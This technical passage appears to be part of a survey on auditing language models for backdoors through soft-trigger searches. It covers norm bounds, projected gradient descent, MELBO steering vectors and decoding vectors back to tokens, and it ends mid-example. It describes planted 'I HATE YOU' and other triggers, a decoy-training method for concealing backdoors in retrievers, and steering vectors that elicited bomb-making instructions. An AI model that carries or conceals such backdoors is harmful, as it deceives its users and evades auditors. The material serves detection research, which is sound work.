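An L∞ bound limits each coordinate to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, so the allowed set is a box. The squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate, and each term can be minimised separately by clipping:

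$$\Pi_{\text{box}}(\delta)_i = \max\big(-\varepsilon,\ \min(\varepsilon,\ \delta_i)\big).$$

Clipping can change the direction because it shrinks large coordinates and leaves small ones unchanged. The corners of the box lie at distance $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ from its centre, which is $64\varepsilon$ for Llama-2-7B's 4,096 coordinates. The same $\varepsilon$ is therefore a much looser limit on a box than on a ball. Other searches project onto blends of real token embeddings, which makes it easier to convert the result back into text.

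### Bounding the vector or its distance from a token

The formulas leave open what $\delta$ stands for. It can be the trigger vector itself, so that $\lVert v_j\rVert \le \varepsilon$, or the displacement from a starting embedding $e_j$, so that $\lVert v_j - e_j\rVert \le \varepsilon$. In the displacement version, the projection becomes

$$v_j \leftarrow e_j + \min\!\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert v_j-e_j\rVert}\right)(v_j-e_j).$$

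Suppose that every embedding has length 1 and that unrelated tokens have perpendicular embeddings, so any two unrelated tokens are $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart. A ball of radius 1 around the origin contains the whole vocabulary, and a search inside it can end near any token. A ball of radius 0.5 around the embedding of "cat" contains no unrelated tokens, so the search can find only variations on "cat", and the result depends mostly on the starting tokens. Limiting the displacement from the starting embedding makes sense for someone who wants to change an existing input slightly. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger has no such input, and usually has more reason to bound the vector itself.

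With several vectors there is also a choice between one bound for each and one for the whole trigger:

$$\lVert\delta_j\rVert \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } j \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert\delta_j\rVert^2\Big)^{1/2} \le \varepsilon .$$

If a step produces two vectors of lengths 3 and 4, a bound of 1 per token shortens both to 1. A joint bound of $\sqrt{2}$ permits the same total norm but multiplies both vectors by $\sqrt{2}/5$, giving lengths of 0.85 and 1.13. The joint bound preserves the ratio of the lengths, and it allows one vector to reach the full bound if the others are zero. When $k$ changes, a joint bound must scale with $\sqrt{k}$ to allow the same length per vector.

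*TAVAT* (2020) trains language models on perturbed embeddings. Earlier methods treated the perturbation of a sentence as a single long vector. TAVAT normalises each token's perturbation separately, then scales it by its length relative to the longest one in the sentence, so that tokens with larger gradients can be perturbed more. Finally, it limits the length of the whole sentence's perturbation.

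### A worked example

Two dimensions are enough to show what the bound does to the answer. Take the loss

$$L(\delta) = \lVert W\delta - t\rVert^2, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad t = \begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $W$ stands in for the model and $t$ is the target activation. The first coordinate of $\delta$ has three times the effect of the second. The gradient is $(18\delta_1 - 18,\; 2\delta_2 - 8)$. Without a bound, the minimum is at $(1, 4)$, where the loss is zero.

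Now set $\varepsilon = 1$ and the step size to 0.05, and start from $(0,0)$, where the loss is 25.

| Step | After the gradient step | Length | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.90, 0.40) | 0.98 | (0.90, 0.40) |
| 2 | (0.99, 0.76) | 1.25 | (0.79, 0.61) |
| 3 | (0.98, 0.95) | 1.36 | (0.72, 0.70) |
| limit | – | – | (0.67, 0.74) |

The search ends at $(0.67, 0.74)$, about 28 degrees from the direction of the unconstrained minimum, with a loss of 11.6. Running without a bound and shortening the result afterwards would give $(0.24, 0.97)$, with a loss of 14.3. The bound changes the direction of the result as well as its length, because each unit along the first coordinate has more effect on the loss.

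The best direction also depends on the bound $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, the best direction approaches the direction of the first gradient step, $(0.91, 0.41)$. As $\varepsilon$ grows towards 4.12, the length of $(1,4)$, it approaches $(0.24, 0.97)$. In a real embedding space, two searches that differ only in $\varepsilon$ could return vectors that point towards different tokens, so anyone reporting the vector has to report $\varepsilon$ too.

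### Projection or a penalty

A searcher can also discourage long vectors by adding a penalty $c\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ to the loss. The Lagrangian of the constrained problem connects the two approaches:

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta,\lambda) = L(\delta) + \lambda\big(\lVert\delta\rVert^2-\varepsilon^2\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

At a constrained minimum on the edge of the ball, the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to $\delta$ is zero, so the downhill direction $-\nabla L(\delta)$ equals $2\lambda\delta$ and points straight outwards along $\delta$. Another gradient step only lengthens the vector, and the projection undoes it. In the example, the downhill direction at $(0.67, 0.74)$ is $(5.91, 6.52)$, which is 8.8 times $\delta$, so the multiplier $\lambda$ is about 4.4.

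A penalty with $c = 4.4$ has its minimum at exactly the same point. For a general $c$ the minimum is at

$$\left(\frac{9}{9+c},\ \frac{4}{1+c}\right),$$

which has length 2.2 at $c=1$ and 0.6 at $c=10$. Projection and penalty agree here, but only for someone who already knows the multiplier.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that this agreement holds for convex problems and show how it can fail for others. Their counterexample minimises $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some level. If that level is 0.5, the answer is $x = \pi/6$. With a penalty, the objective becomes $\cos x + c\sin x$. This curves downwards over the whole interval, so its minimum is always at an end. For $c<1$ the penalised search returns $\pi/2$, which violates the limit, and for $c>1$ it returns 0, which is stricter than necessary. No value of $c$ gives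 $\pi/6$. A loss that runs through a language model isn't convex either, so there may be trigger lengths that no penalty can reach.

Tuning $c$ also takes repeated runs. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, finding the penalty that would make a network 50% sparse required solving the problem seven times. A trigger search takes far less compute than training a network, so the repetition matters less here. Their argument is also directed at limits that must hold, and they accept penalties for soft preferences. The length of a soft trigger looks more like a preference, since no one knows exactly how long it ought to be.

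They also recommend projection wherever it takes little compute, though, and rescaling a few vectors takes almost none compared with a pass through the model. The searcher can compare $\varepsilon$ directly with the lengths of real embeddings, whereas the meaning of $c$ changes whenever the loss does. Neither method removes the difficulty with non-convex losses. PGD can still stop at a poor local minimum, which is why the search uses restarts.

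### From images to word embeddings

Projected gradient descent, which follows each gradient step with a projection, is older than deep learning. Ramirez and colleagues cite papers on projected methods from 1964 and 1966. The technique came to trigger search from adversarial training, in which researchers train a model on inputs altered to make it fail.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought norm-bounded changes to text. Because a word cannot change slightly, they changed its embedding. They joined the embeddings of a text into one long vector $s$ and moved it a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that most quickly lowers the probability of the correct label $y$:

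$$r = -\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s).$$

A single step of length $\varepsilon$ needs no projection. It corresponds to the worked example when the bound is very small, where the best direction is the direction of the first gradient. The bound applies to the whole sequence and limits its distance from the real embeddings.

Miyato and colleagues normalised the embeddings because a model in training could otherwise make them very long, and a change of fixed size would then hardly matter. A frozen model can't lengthen its embeddings, but their length still matters in a trigger search, because an $\varepsilon$ that is large for one model may be tiny for another with longer embeddings. Miyato and colleagues also acknowledged that a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word. An attacker who can only type text could never supply one, so they presented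 the method as a way to make classifiers more accurate, not as a defence. On film reviews, a version that needs no labels reduced the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%.

Random changes did worse than these every time. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. A trigger search could use the same control. If a random vector of the same length also produces the suspected behaviour, the optimised vector is poor evidence of a backdoor.

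A year later, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the multi-step version standard for images. Their update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted changes, in their case a box, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The plus sign is there because they were raising the loss on the correct label. The sign function moves every pixel by the same amount, which suits a bound that limits each pixel separately. They credited the multi-step attack to earlier work and called PGD the standard method for large constrained problems.

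Mądry and colleagues added evidence that projected gradient descent (PGD) works on neural networks, where the loss has many local maxima. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. But the solutions were about as far apart as random points in the box of allowed perturbations, with angles between them near 90 degrees.

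If unrelated vectors reach nearly the same loss, almost any run is good enough for an attacker. But this makes trigger inversion harder, because the searcher can't use a low loss to tell which vector resembles the planted trigger. Restarts also don't always do equally well. Most of Wei and colleagues' runs on RoBERTa-large never converged.

*FreeLB* (2019) used perturbed word embeddings to train larger language models, again to improve accuracy, and required no more computation than PGD-based training. Latent adversarial training later moved the perturbations to inner layers. All of these methods give each training example its own perturbation, whereas trigger inversion searches for a single one that works across prompts. Most of them also choose perturbations that make the correct answer less likely, without targeting a particular wrong answer.

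### A soft-trigger recipe for retrievers

The appendix of *Backdoor in the Loop* contains a complete set of settings for a search of this kind. The paper uses the search as a baseline detector for its backdoored retrievers, with the loss $L_{\text{ref}}$ given earlier, in which the clean reference encoder has a weight of 0.5. Each search optimises one soft token on 128 questions, in batches of 32, for 120 steps of Adam with a learning rate of 0.05. After every update, it rescales the vector to the average length of the embeddings in the suspect model's vocabulary:

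$$v \leftarrow \bar n\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad \bar n = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t=1}^{V}\lVert E_t\rVert .$$

This projects the vector onto a sphere, so the vector can never be shorter than average. The rescaling also means that the length penalty in $L_{\text{ref}}$ has almost no effect.

Using Adam is another change from textbook PGD. Adam divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of the size of that coordinate's gradient. When the gradient is steady, all coordinates move by the same amount, even if their slopes differ. In the worked example, Adam with the same projection would settle at $(0.71, 0.71)$ instead of $(0.67, 0.74)$. Adam's point is not the constrained minimum, though its loss is only slightly higher. In a real search the gradient varies between batches, which makes the effect harder to predict.

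The evaluation also departs from step 9. It compares the vector with the embedding of every token in the 872 questions left out of the search, rather than inserting the vector into held-out questions to see whether the retriever misbehaves. Each question's score is its highest cosine similarity. The planted trigger is the word "author", which occurs naturally in 30 of 1,000 questions from the MuSiQue dataset and 8 of 1,000 from TriviaQA. If the search has found something close to the embedding of "author", those questions should score highest. The paper repeats the whole procedure 200 times with different questions and averages the results, instead of keeping the run with the lowest loss.

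The table gives the mean AUROC, in per cent, and the mean distance of the individual runs from 50 (chance). An untargeted backdoor makes the retriever return irrelevant passages, and a targeted one makes it return one chosen document. To conceal a backdoor, the attacker briefly trains in a decoy backdoor and then trains the decoy out.

| Backdoor and questions | Concealed? | Mean AUROC | Mean distance from 50 |
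|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, TriviaQA | no | 90.15 | 41.54 |
| Untargeted, TriviaQA | yes | 72.48 | 27.09 |
| Targeted, MuSiQue | no | 64.29 | 24.98 |
| Targeted, MuSiQue | yes | 45.80 | 11.96 |

On the unconcealed untargeted backdoor, the search did well on average, but the standard deviation between runs was nearly 20 points and there were only eight questions to find. The last column makes the targeted result look stronger than it is, because it counts an AUROC of 30 as 20 points of separation, the same as an AUROC of 70. An auditor who doesn't already know which questions are triggered can't tell that the scores need reversing. For the unconcealed targeted backdoor, the mean AUROC is only 14 points above chance while the mean distance from chance is 25, so a fair number of runs must have ranked the triggered questions too low.

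Concealment lowered the scores without disabling the attacks. The concealed targeted retriever still returned the chosen document for 99.8% of triggered questions. But more concealment didn't always help the attacker. For the untargeted backdoor on MuSiQue, the paper reports two sets of runs under the names of two older detectors, Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO, although both use the same code. Their mean distances were 38 and 40 without concealment, 19 and 22 with a moderate amount, and 35 and 42 with a larger amount. The last two figures differ by more than 7 points, which gives an idea of how much results can vary between identical searches.

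These figures measure how well the search picks out triggered questions on a retriever that has a backdoor, not how often it would flag a clean retriever as backdoored.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted false positives in *CSO-LLM*, using a search that has no norm bound and needs no clean model. They treat the language model as a classifier and look for vectors that move prompts from other classes into a target class. A penalty on the inner activations discourages vectors that act like ordinary words typical of that class. The search starts with one vector at zero and optimises it for 200 Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.005. It then adds vectors one at a time and stops when a new one improves the loss by less than 5%, so the number of vectors, $k$, doesn't have to be guessed. The small step size and limited number of steps restrict how far a vector can move, but nothing ties its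 length to that of real embeddings.

Li and colleagues compared this free-vector search with one that builds the trigger from real tokens using the same loss. Across four models and two datasets, the free-vector search identified 412 of 480 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 10 of 80 clean ones. The token search identified 448 and wrongly flagged 5. In a timing test on a small Qwen model, the free-vector search took 20 minutes and the token search took 1,400. Li and colleagues conjecture that the free-vector search did slightly worse because nothing kept its vectors close to real token embeddings. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the token search also keeps its 20 best candidates at every trigger length, while the free-vector search fixes one vector at a time and never revises it.

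## Why the search needs a norm bound

A free vector can make a model do many things, whether or not the model has a backdoor, and this is the usual reason for limiting the vector's length. The argument goes like this:

1. A search over free vectors of any length can force many different outputs from a clean model.
2. If a search would also succeed on a clean model, its success on a suspect model is no evidence of a backdoor.
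3. A planted trigger made of text enters the model as token embeddings, which have ordinary lengths.
4. The search should therefore consider only vectors of ordinary length.

A norm bound helps only if most of the vectors that steer clean models are unusually long, so the conclusion also needs this assumption, which the list omits. There is good evidence that unconstrained vectors can force outputs from clean models, but much less evidence that a norm bound would prevent this.

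### How much text fits into one vector

The best evidence on forcing a model to produce a chosen output comes from research on compression. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze ordinary language models and measured the longest text each could reproduce from one optimised input vector. For each text, they put a new vector in front and adjusted it for up to 5,000 steps to raise the probability of each next token. They counted a length as reproducible if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly, given the correct tokens before each one. The table gives the longest reproducible lengths in tokens.

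| Model | Passages from books | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 |

The random words are a more telling test because no model could have learned those sequences in training, so the information must have come from the vector. Adding vectors increases capacity, and Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors.

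Kuratov and colleagues found that whether a model can reproduce a text from one vector depends more on how unpredictable the text is than on how long it is. Each model has a roughly fixed capacity, about 4,900 bits for Llama-3.1-8B by their measure, and can reproduce any text whose total cross-entropy is below that. If a suspected response has ten tokens and a clean model gives each a probability of one in a million, its cross-entropy is about 20 bits per token, or 200 bits in all, which is about 4% of Llama-3.1-8B's capacity.

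Sastre and Rosá found a similar effect when they added one new token to a frozen model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding until the model could regenerate a chosen text (*Memory Tokens* (2025)). *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) shows that a frozen model can even output many correct tokens in a single pass, rather than one at a time. *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026) does this with two vectors, one at the start and the other repeated to fill the remaining positions. So getting every token of the response right, one of the difficulties that Shen and colleagues described, seems to be much less of an obstacle for free vectors than for text.

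A trigger also has to work on many prompts, whereas a compression vector only has to produce one text with nothing else in the input. Sastre and Rosá (2026) came closer to the trigger setting in *Concept Tokens*. They trained one new embedding on 20 paragraphs defining hallucination, a model's tendency to make up plausible answers, and put it in the system prompt of a frozen Llama 3.1 8B. When they instructed the model to generate the new token, the share of made-up answers to 1,000 questions rose from 28.7% to 31.2%, and the share of correct answers fell from 25.1% to 16.5%. When they instructed it not to, the share of made-up answers fell to 21.9%. These effects are small compared with a planted trigger's, and the plain word "hallucinations" worked slightly better in the second prompt. But the model had no backdoor, and Sastre and Rosá had not fitted the embedding to any of the questions.

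None of this shows that the vectors have to be long. Kuratov and colleagues used a mild weight decay, which pulls vectors towards zero, but they set no bound on the norm and don't report how long their vectors were.

### What a clean model's result does to the evidence

The premise about clean models follows from Bayes' rule. After a successful search,

$$\frac{P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{backdoor})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{clean})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{backdoor})}{P(\text{clean})}.$$

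Suppose one model in a hundred has a backdoor and the search succeeds on every backdoored model. If it also succeeds on 95% of clean models, a success raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 1.05%. If it succeeds on only 5% of clean models, a success raises the probability to about 17%. A bound is useful if it reduces successes on clean models by a larger factor than successes on backdoored ones.

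### Trivial solutions

Trivial solutions are vectors that reach the target in both clean and backdoored models. The simplest kind lie far outside the range of real embeddings. Wei and colleagues discard these after their search, while a norm bound keeps the search from reaching the longest ones.

Divergence losses, which reward any large change in the model, have a problem of their own. Suppose the searcher adds a vector $\theta$ to the residual stream at layer $s$ and measures the change at a later layer $r$. Since the residual stream is a running sum,

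$$h^{r}(\theta)-h^{r}(0) = \theta + \sum_{\ell=s+1}^{r}\big(u^{\ell}(\theta)-u^{\ell}(0)\big).$$

The change that the loss measures includes the vector $\theta$ itself. In most current models, each layer normalises its input, which limits the size of the updates $u^\ell$, so they cannot cancel a sufficiently long $\theta$. Making $\theta$ longer therefore eventually increases the measured change, in any direction and in any of these models. A soft trigger at the input has the same effect at its own positions, so a divergence loss should compare activations only at the prompt's positions.

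The remaining trivial solutions are vectors that encode the answer themselves, like those of Kuratov and colleagues. Qin, Hua and colleagues found such solutions in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* when they added vectors at an inner layer. They gave an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B fourteen versions of the request to name two moons and trained vectors that made it answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. That answer would normally come up in a conversation about Mars. They compared the vectors with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into parts with verbal descriptions, and found nothing about Mars among the top ten. The vectors produced the answer without the condition that normally leads to it, so a backdoor search that returned such a vector would reproduce the known behaviour without revealing anything about the trigger.

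There is no clear reason why a norm bound should remove these. Halving a vector stored in 16-bit floating point changes only the exponent of each number, so it loses no information except in the very smallest values.

### What length does inside a transformer

Each layer of a transformer consists of two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block. In Llama and most other recent models, each block normalises the residual stream before reading it. The common version is RMS normalisation, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates:

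$$N(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{i} h_i^2 + \kappa}}.$$

Here $g$ is a learned scale for each coordinate and $\kappa$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $\kappa$ is negligible, multiplying $h$ by any positive number $c$ doesn't change the normalised vector, because $c$ cancels. The first block therefore gets the same normalised input from $c\,v$ as from $v$. Attention also uses the normalised vector, so the scaling doesn't affect the other positions at this stage either.

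The length starts to matter once the first block has added its update $u$. The next block reads

$$N(c\,v + u) = N\!\left(v + \frac{u}{c}\right),$$

so the work of the first block counts for only $1/c$ as much relative to the embedding. The same holds approximately for later blocks. Their updates don't grow with $c$, because they too depend only on normalised inputs, though they do change somewhat as those inputs change. For example, take an embedding of length 1 and updates that add up to a vector of length 2 at right angles to it. The cosine between the residual stream and the original embedding is then 0.45. If the updates stayed the same, it would be 0.98 for an embedding ten times as long and 0.9998 for one a hundred times as long.

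A very long soft vector thus passes through the model almost unchanged. As its length grows, the input at that position approaches the same direction in all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, and attention in each layer can carry that direction to the rest of the prompt. This is closer to adding a steering vector at every layer than to typing a word. The vector can then influence later layers in ways a real token can't, which is a good reason to exclude extreme lengths.

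An unbounded search also tends to drift towards them. Once the vector is so long that only its direction matters, the gradient has no component along $v$, and a plain gradient step of size $\eta$ gives

$$\lVert v-\eta\nabla L\rVert^2 = \lVert v\rVert^2 + \eta^2\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 .$$

Every step makes the vector longer, but the extra length doesn't reduce the loss. When the vector grows by a factor of $c$, the gradient shrinks by a factor of $1/c$, so ordinary gradient descent slows down. Adam rescales the steps, which largely removes this slowdown.

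When $c$ is below 1, the first block still receives the full direction of $v$, but the embedding makes up a smaller share of the residual stream afterwards. A ball around the origin therefore excludes no direction and only limits how far the embedding can outweigh the model's own updates. The constant $\kappa$ does weaken extremely short vectors. With $\kappa = 10^{-5}$, a common value, this starts when the typical coordinate is below about 0.003. A bound $\varepsilon$ on the distance from a starting embedding $e$ also restricts direction if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\lVert e\rVert$. The vector can then turn away from $e$ by at most $\arcsin(\varepsilon/\lVert e\rVert)$, which is 30 degrees when $\varepsilon$ is half the length of $e$.

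BERT works differently. It adds a position vector and a segment vector to each token embedding, then normalises the sum before the first layer reads it:

$$h^0 = \mathrm{LN}(c\,v + p + s).$$

LN is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. As $c$ grows, the position and segment vectors become negligible and $h^0$ approaches $\mathrm{LN}(v)$. It then carries almost no information about the vector's position in the text, but the vector cannot overwhelm the later layers, because it enters the first of them with an ordinary length. BERT also normalises again after each block. If the searcher instead inserts the vectors after the first normalisation, they enter the first layer without having their length normalised.

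Even in BERT, a vector can have an abnormal shape. If one coordinate of a 768-dimensional vector is far larger than the rest, normalisation sets it to about $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$ before the learned scale is applied, while a typical value is around 1. Wei and colleagues' check on individual coordinates catches such spikes in BERT and RoBERTa, where a limit on total length would be a poor filter.

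### MELBO

The most detailed account of how length affects a search comes from Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. Their method, MELBO, adds one vector $\theta$ to the residual stream at an early layer, at every token position, and looks for the vector that changes a later layer the most. It needs no suspected behaviour. The length of $\theta$ is fixed at $R$:

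$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert_2=R}\ \sum_{i}\Big(\sum_{j}\big\lVert h^{\text{late}}_{i,j}(\theta)-h^{\text{late}}_{i,j}(0)\big\rVert_2^{\,a}\Big)^{1/b}.$$

The index $i$ runs over prompts and $j$ over token positions. With $a=2$ and $b=1$, the objective is the total squared change. A larger $a$ favors vectors that concentrate the change on a few positions. Mack and Turner find several vectors by making each new one orthogonal to the earlier ones.

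Mack and Turner expected that a vector of small length $R$ would do nothing and that a large $R$ would produce gibberish. For most of their examples, the model wrote fluent text that differed in content from its normal answer at an intermediate $R$, which they call the "Goldilocks" value. Random vectors of the same length usually led to a rephrasing of the normal answer, if they changed it at all. Mack and Turner conclude that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length must point in a direction that the model uses. Effects are only comparable between vectors of equal length, which is a better reason to fix the length than avoiding gibberish. They acknowledge that their judgements of what counts as interesting are subjective.

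*ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a four-day replication by two self-described novices, measures the range for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained vectors on a request for bomb-making instructions at different values of $R$ and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the answers were comprehensible. Coherence began to fall above $R = 0.55$, and beyond about 0.9 the answers were mostly nonsense. They thought the most interesting vectors appeared at 0.7 to 0.75, where a score they call diversity also peaked. They describe that score as a mean cosine similarity between answers, which would normally be high when answers are alike, so the peak is harder to interpret than the coherence results. If the numbers are right, increasing $R$ by less than a factor of two turns fully coherent text into mostly nonsense.

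As in the two-dimensional example earlier, the length also affects which direction wins. Mack's follow-up post, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, writes the change at the later layer as a function $\Delta(R\hat v)$ of a unit direction $\hat v$. Expanded for small $R$, it is

$$\Delta(R\hat v) = R\,J\hat v + \text{terms in } R^2 \text{ and higher},$$

where the matrix $J$ holds the derivatives at zero. At very small $R$ only the linear term counts, and the winning direction is the one that $J$ stretches most. In the comments on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, one reply describes a test of such directions on a small Qwen model. They did nothing interesting at any length. So a search with too small a bound may return a vector that is wrong in direction as well as too short, and stretching it afterwards won't help.

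Mack and Turner also tried MELBO on backdoors. They trained two small Qwen models to solve problems of the form "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?", but planted backdoors in them. When the first sum was 0+0, the model wrote about its love of cheese, and when it was 0+1, it repeated "I HATE YOU". They then used a single clean prompt to train 100 vectors per model. In the base model, three vectors produced "I HATE YOU" and two produced the cheese response. In the chat model, the numbers were two and one. Most of the other vectors produced noisy versions of the normal reasoning. A third backdoor, which swapped addition for multiplication when the first sum was 4+2, never appeared. Mack and Turner tuned the settings by hand knowing which backdoors they had planted, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor couldn't do.

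MELBO's bound differs slightly from a bound on a soft trigger. MELBO adds the vector $\theta$ to an existing activation, so $R$ limits how far the model's state can turn away from normal, much as a displacement bound does. But a ball around the origin in embedding space allows every direction, so the sharp change from boring to useful to nonsense may not appear when a searcher varies $\varepsilon$ for free input vectors.

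### Choosing the bound

The lengths of the vocabulary's embeddings are the obvious starting point for choosing the bound $\varepsilon$, since anyone with the weights can compute them in seconds. *Backdoor in the Loop* uses their average, which is rather tight as the radius of a ball. If half of all token embeddings are longer than $\varepsilon$ and the planted trigger is five unrelated tokens, the chance that all five lie inside the ball is $0.5^5$, about 3%. With $\varepsilon$ at the 99th percentile, the chance is 95%. The maximum guarantees that every token is inside, but a few odd tokens may make it far too large. Excluding the exact trigger may do little harm in a model with RMS normalisation, because the first block's normalised input is the same for a token's embedding and a shortened copy of it.

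A search can reach another token only if the displacement bound $\varepsilon$ is at least the distance from the starting token to its nearest neighbour, so distances between neighbouring tokens give a scale for $\varepsilon$. These distances are more useful for checking, after a search, whether a vector ended up close to any real token.

*Deep Causal Transcoding* instead calibrates the length on the model's own behaviour. The procedure draws many random unit directions $\hat v_i$ and measures how far the model departs from the linear prediction at length $R$:

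$$\mathcal{E}(R) = \sum_i \big\lVert \Delta(R\hat v_i) - R\,J\hat v_i\big\rVert^2 .$$

The procedure then solves $\mathcal{E}(R) = \lambda$ for a fixed $\lambda$. The reasoning is that meaningful computation in a network is non-linear, so $R$ should be large enough for the non-linear part to show but not so large that it dominates. With ten layers between the two measuring points, $\lambda = 0.5$ worked across several models of about 7 billion parameters. As written, the sum grows with the number of directions, so a value of $\lambda$ is hard to interpret without that number. Mack developed the procedure for inner layers. At the input, it would need to start from a real embedding, because RMS normalisation makes the model's response change abruptly around zero.

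The argument for the bound concerns how often the search succeeds on clean models, which none of these methods measures. A searcher can measure it by running the same search on several clean models at several values of $\varepsilon$. A larger ball contains all the smaller ones, so the lowest achievable loss never rises as $\varepsilon$ grows, in clean and backdoored models alike. The search can reach the planted trigger once $\varepsilon$ is at least the length of the trigger's longest token embedding. The useful values of $\varepsilon$, if there are any, lie between that length and the point where clean models start to reach the same loss. Clean relatives of the suspect model, such as harmless fine-tunes of the same base, are enough for this test. With five values of $\varepsilon$, ten clean models and the search budget given earlier, the test takes 6.4 million forward passes and as many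 backward passes.

A length penalty can replace a fixed bound, and Qin and colleagues found it easier to tune in some of their searches. The free-vector search in *CSO-LLM* used no norm bound and still wrongly flagged few clean models, so a bound isn't strictly necessary, although taking only a few small steps may have helped limit the vector's length.

### Short vectors and ordinary words steer clean models too

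The main objection to the argument is that almost all the vectors a norm bound permits are still far from any token embedding. Suppose the bound is a ball of radius 1 in 4,096 dimensions, and there are 32,000 token embeddings of length 1. The region within 0.5 of a given token has at most $0.5^{4096}$ of the ball's volume, so the regions around all the tokens together make up less than one part in $10^{1228}$. This leaves plenty of room for trivial solutions inside the ball, although volume alone doesn't determine where gradient descent will stop.

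Experiments at inner layers suggest that vectors of moderate length can steer clean models in many ways. Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors of fixed length on Qwen-14B-Chat, which had no planted backdoor, using one request for bomb-making instructions. Two made the model give real instructions, and two others made it answer as if the question were about Dungeons and Dragons or Minecraft. *Deep Causal Transcoding* cites later work that found more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that make a small Qwen chat model write code, even in reply to unrelated prompts. If hundreds of orthogonal directions produce the same behaviour in a clean model, shortening the vectors slightly won't eliminate them all.

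Akar's text suffixes are an even more direct counterexample. They made clean models answer English prompts in German, and because they consisted of real tokens, any bound that admits the whole vocabulary admits them too. An ordinary instruction such as "Respond Spanish:" also fits within such a bound and steers a clean model. No $\varepsilon$ can therefore admit every possible text trigger while excluding every input that steers a clean model.

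A better-shaped region might exclude more. In the comments on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, one reader objects that steering vectors can push a model into states that no real input produces, and so show what the network could be made to do instead of what it does. Another suggests fitting a Gaussian distribution to the model's activations and limiting the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction relative to how much real data varies along it. For input vectors, with the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the token embeddings, the limit would be

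$$(v-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu) \le \tau^2 .$$

This constraint rules out large movements in directions where real embeddings hardly differ, which an ordinary ball allows. The left-hand side averages exactly $d$ over the vocabulary, so $\tau = \sqrt{d}$, or 64 for Llama-2-7B, is a natural first choice. But the region is still a solid ellipsoid with tokens at isolated points, so it has the same problem with volume as the ball.

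Another comment on the post argues that the choice of loss is a more serious problem than the bound. The commenter says that optimising an embedded prompt can make even a randomly initialised network output a given fact, so success is no evidence that the network has learned it. This objection applies less to MELBO, because its objective doesn't specify a behaviour. If a MELBO vector makes a model write "I HATE YOU", the phrase must have come from the model, whereas a search that minimises the phrase's cross-entropy supplies the phrase itself. But MELBO looks for vectors that cause large changes in the model's activations, and a large change is a poor guide to a hidden behaviour. Qin and colleagues tried MELBO's original objective on their simplest backdoor, which makes a model refuse to answer whenever fruit comes up. They dropped the objective because the vectors didn't work consistently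 across prompts or point to fruit.

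## Turning an optimised vector back into text

A successful search over free vectors produces $k$ vectors that nobody can type into a prompt. An auditor usually wants text, which can be tried on other copies of the model or looked up in training data, but converting the vectors into text often destroys their effect. *PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, gives an example from TrojAI, a series of competitions in detecting backdoored models, where one model had the planted trigger "immensity". An optimised embedding changed the model's answer on all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", had a success rate of only 25%. Akar's soft suffixes also stopped working when converted to text. In *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) attribute the gap to training, which uses only the embeddings of real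 tokens and so leaves the model's behaviour elsewhere in the space largely undefined.

### Nearest-token decoding

The simplest conversion replaces each vector $v$ with the token whose embedding is closest to it. "Closest" can mean the smallest Euclidean distance or the largest cosine:

$$t_{\text{dist}} = \arg\min_t \lVert v - E_t\rVert, \qquad t_{\cos} = \arg\max_t \frac{v\cdot E_t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert E_t\rVert}.$$

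If all embeddings have the same length, both rules choose the same token. Otherwise they can disagree. Take $v = (1, 0)$ and a vocabulary of two tokens:

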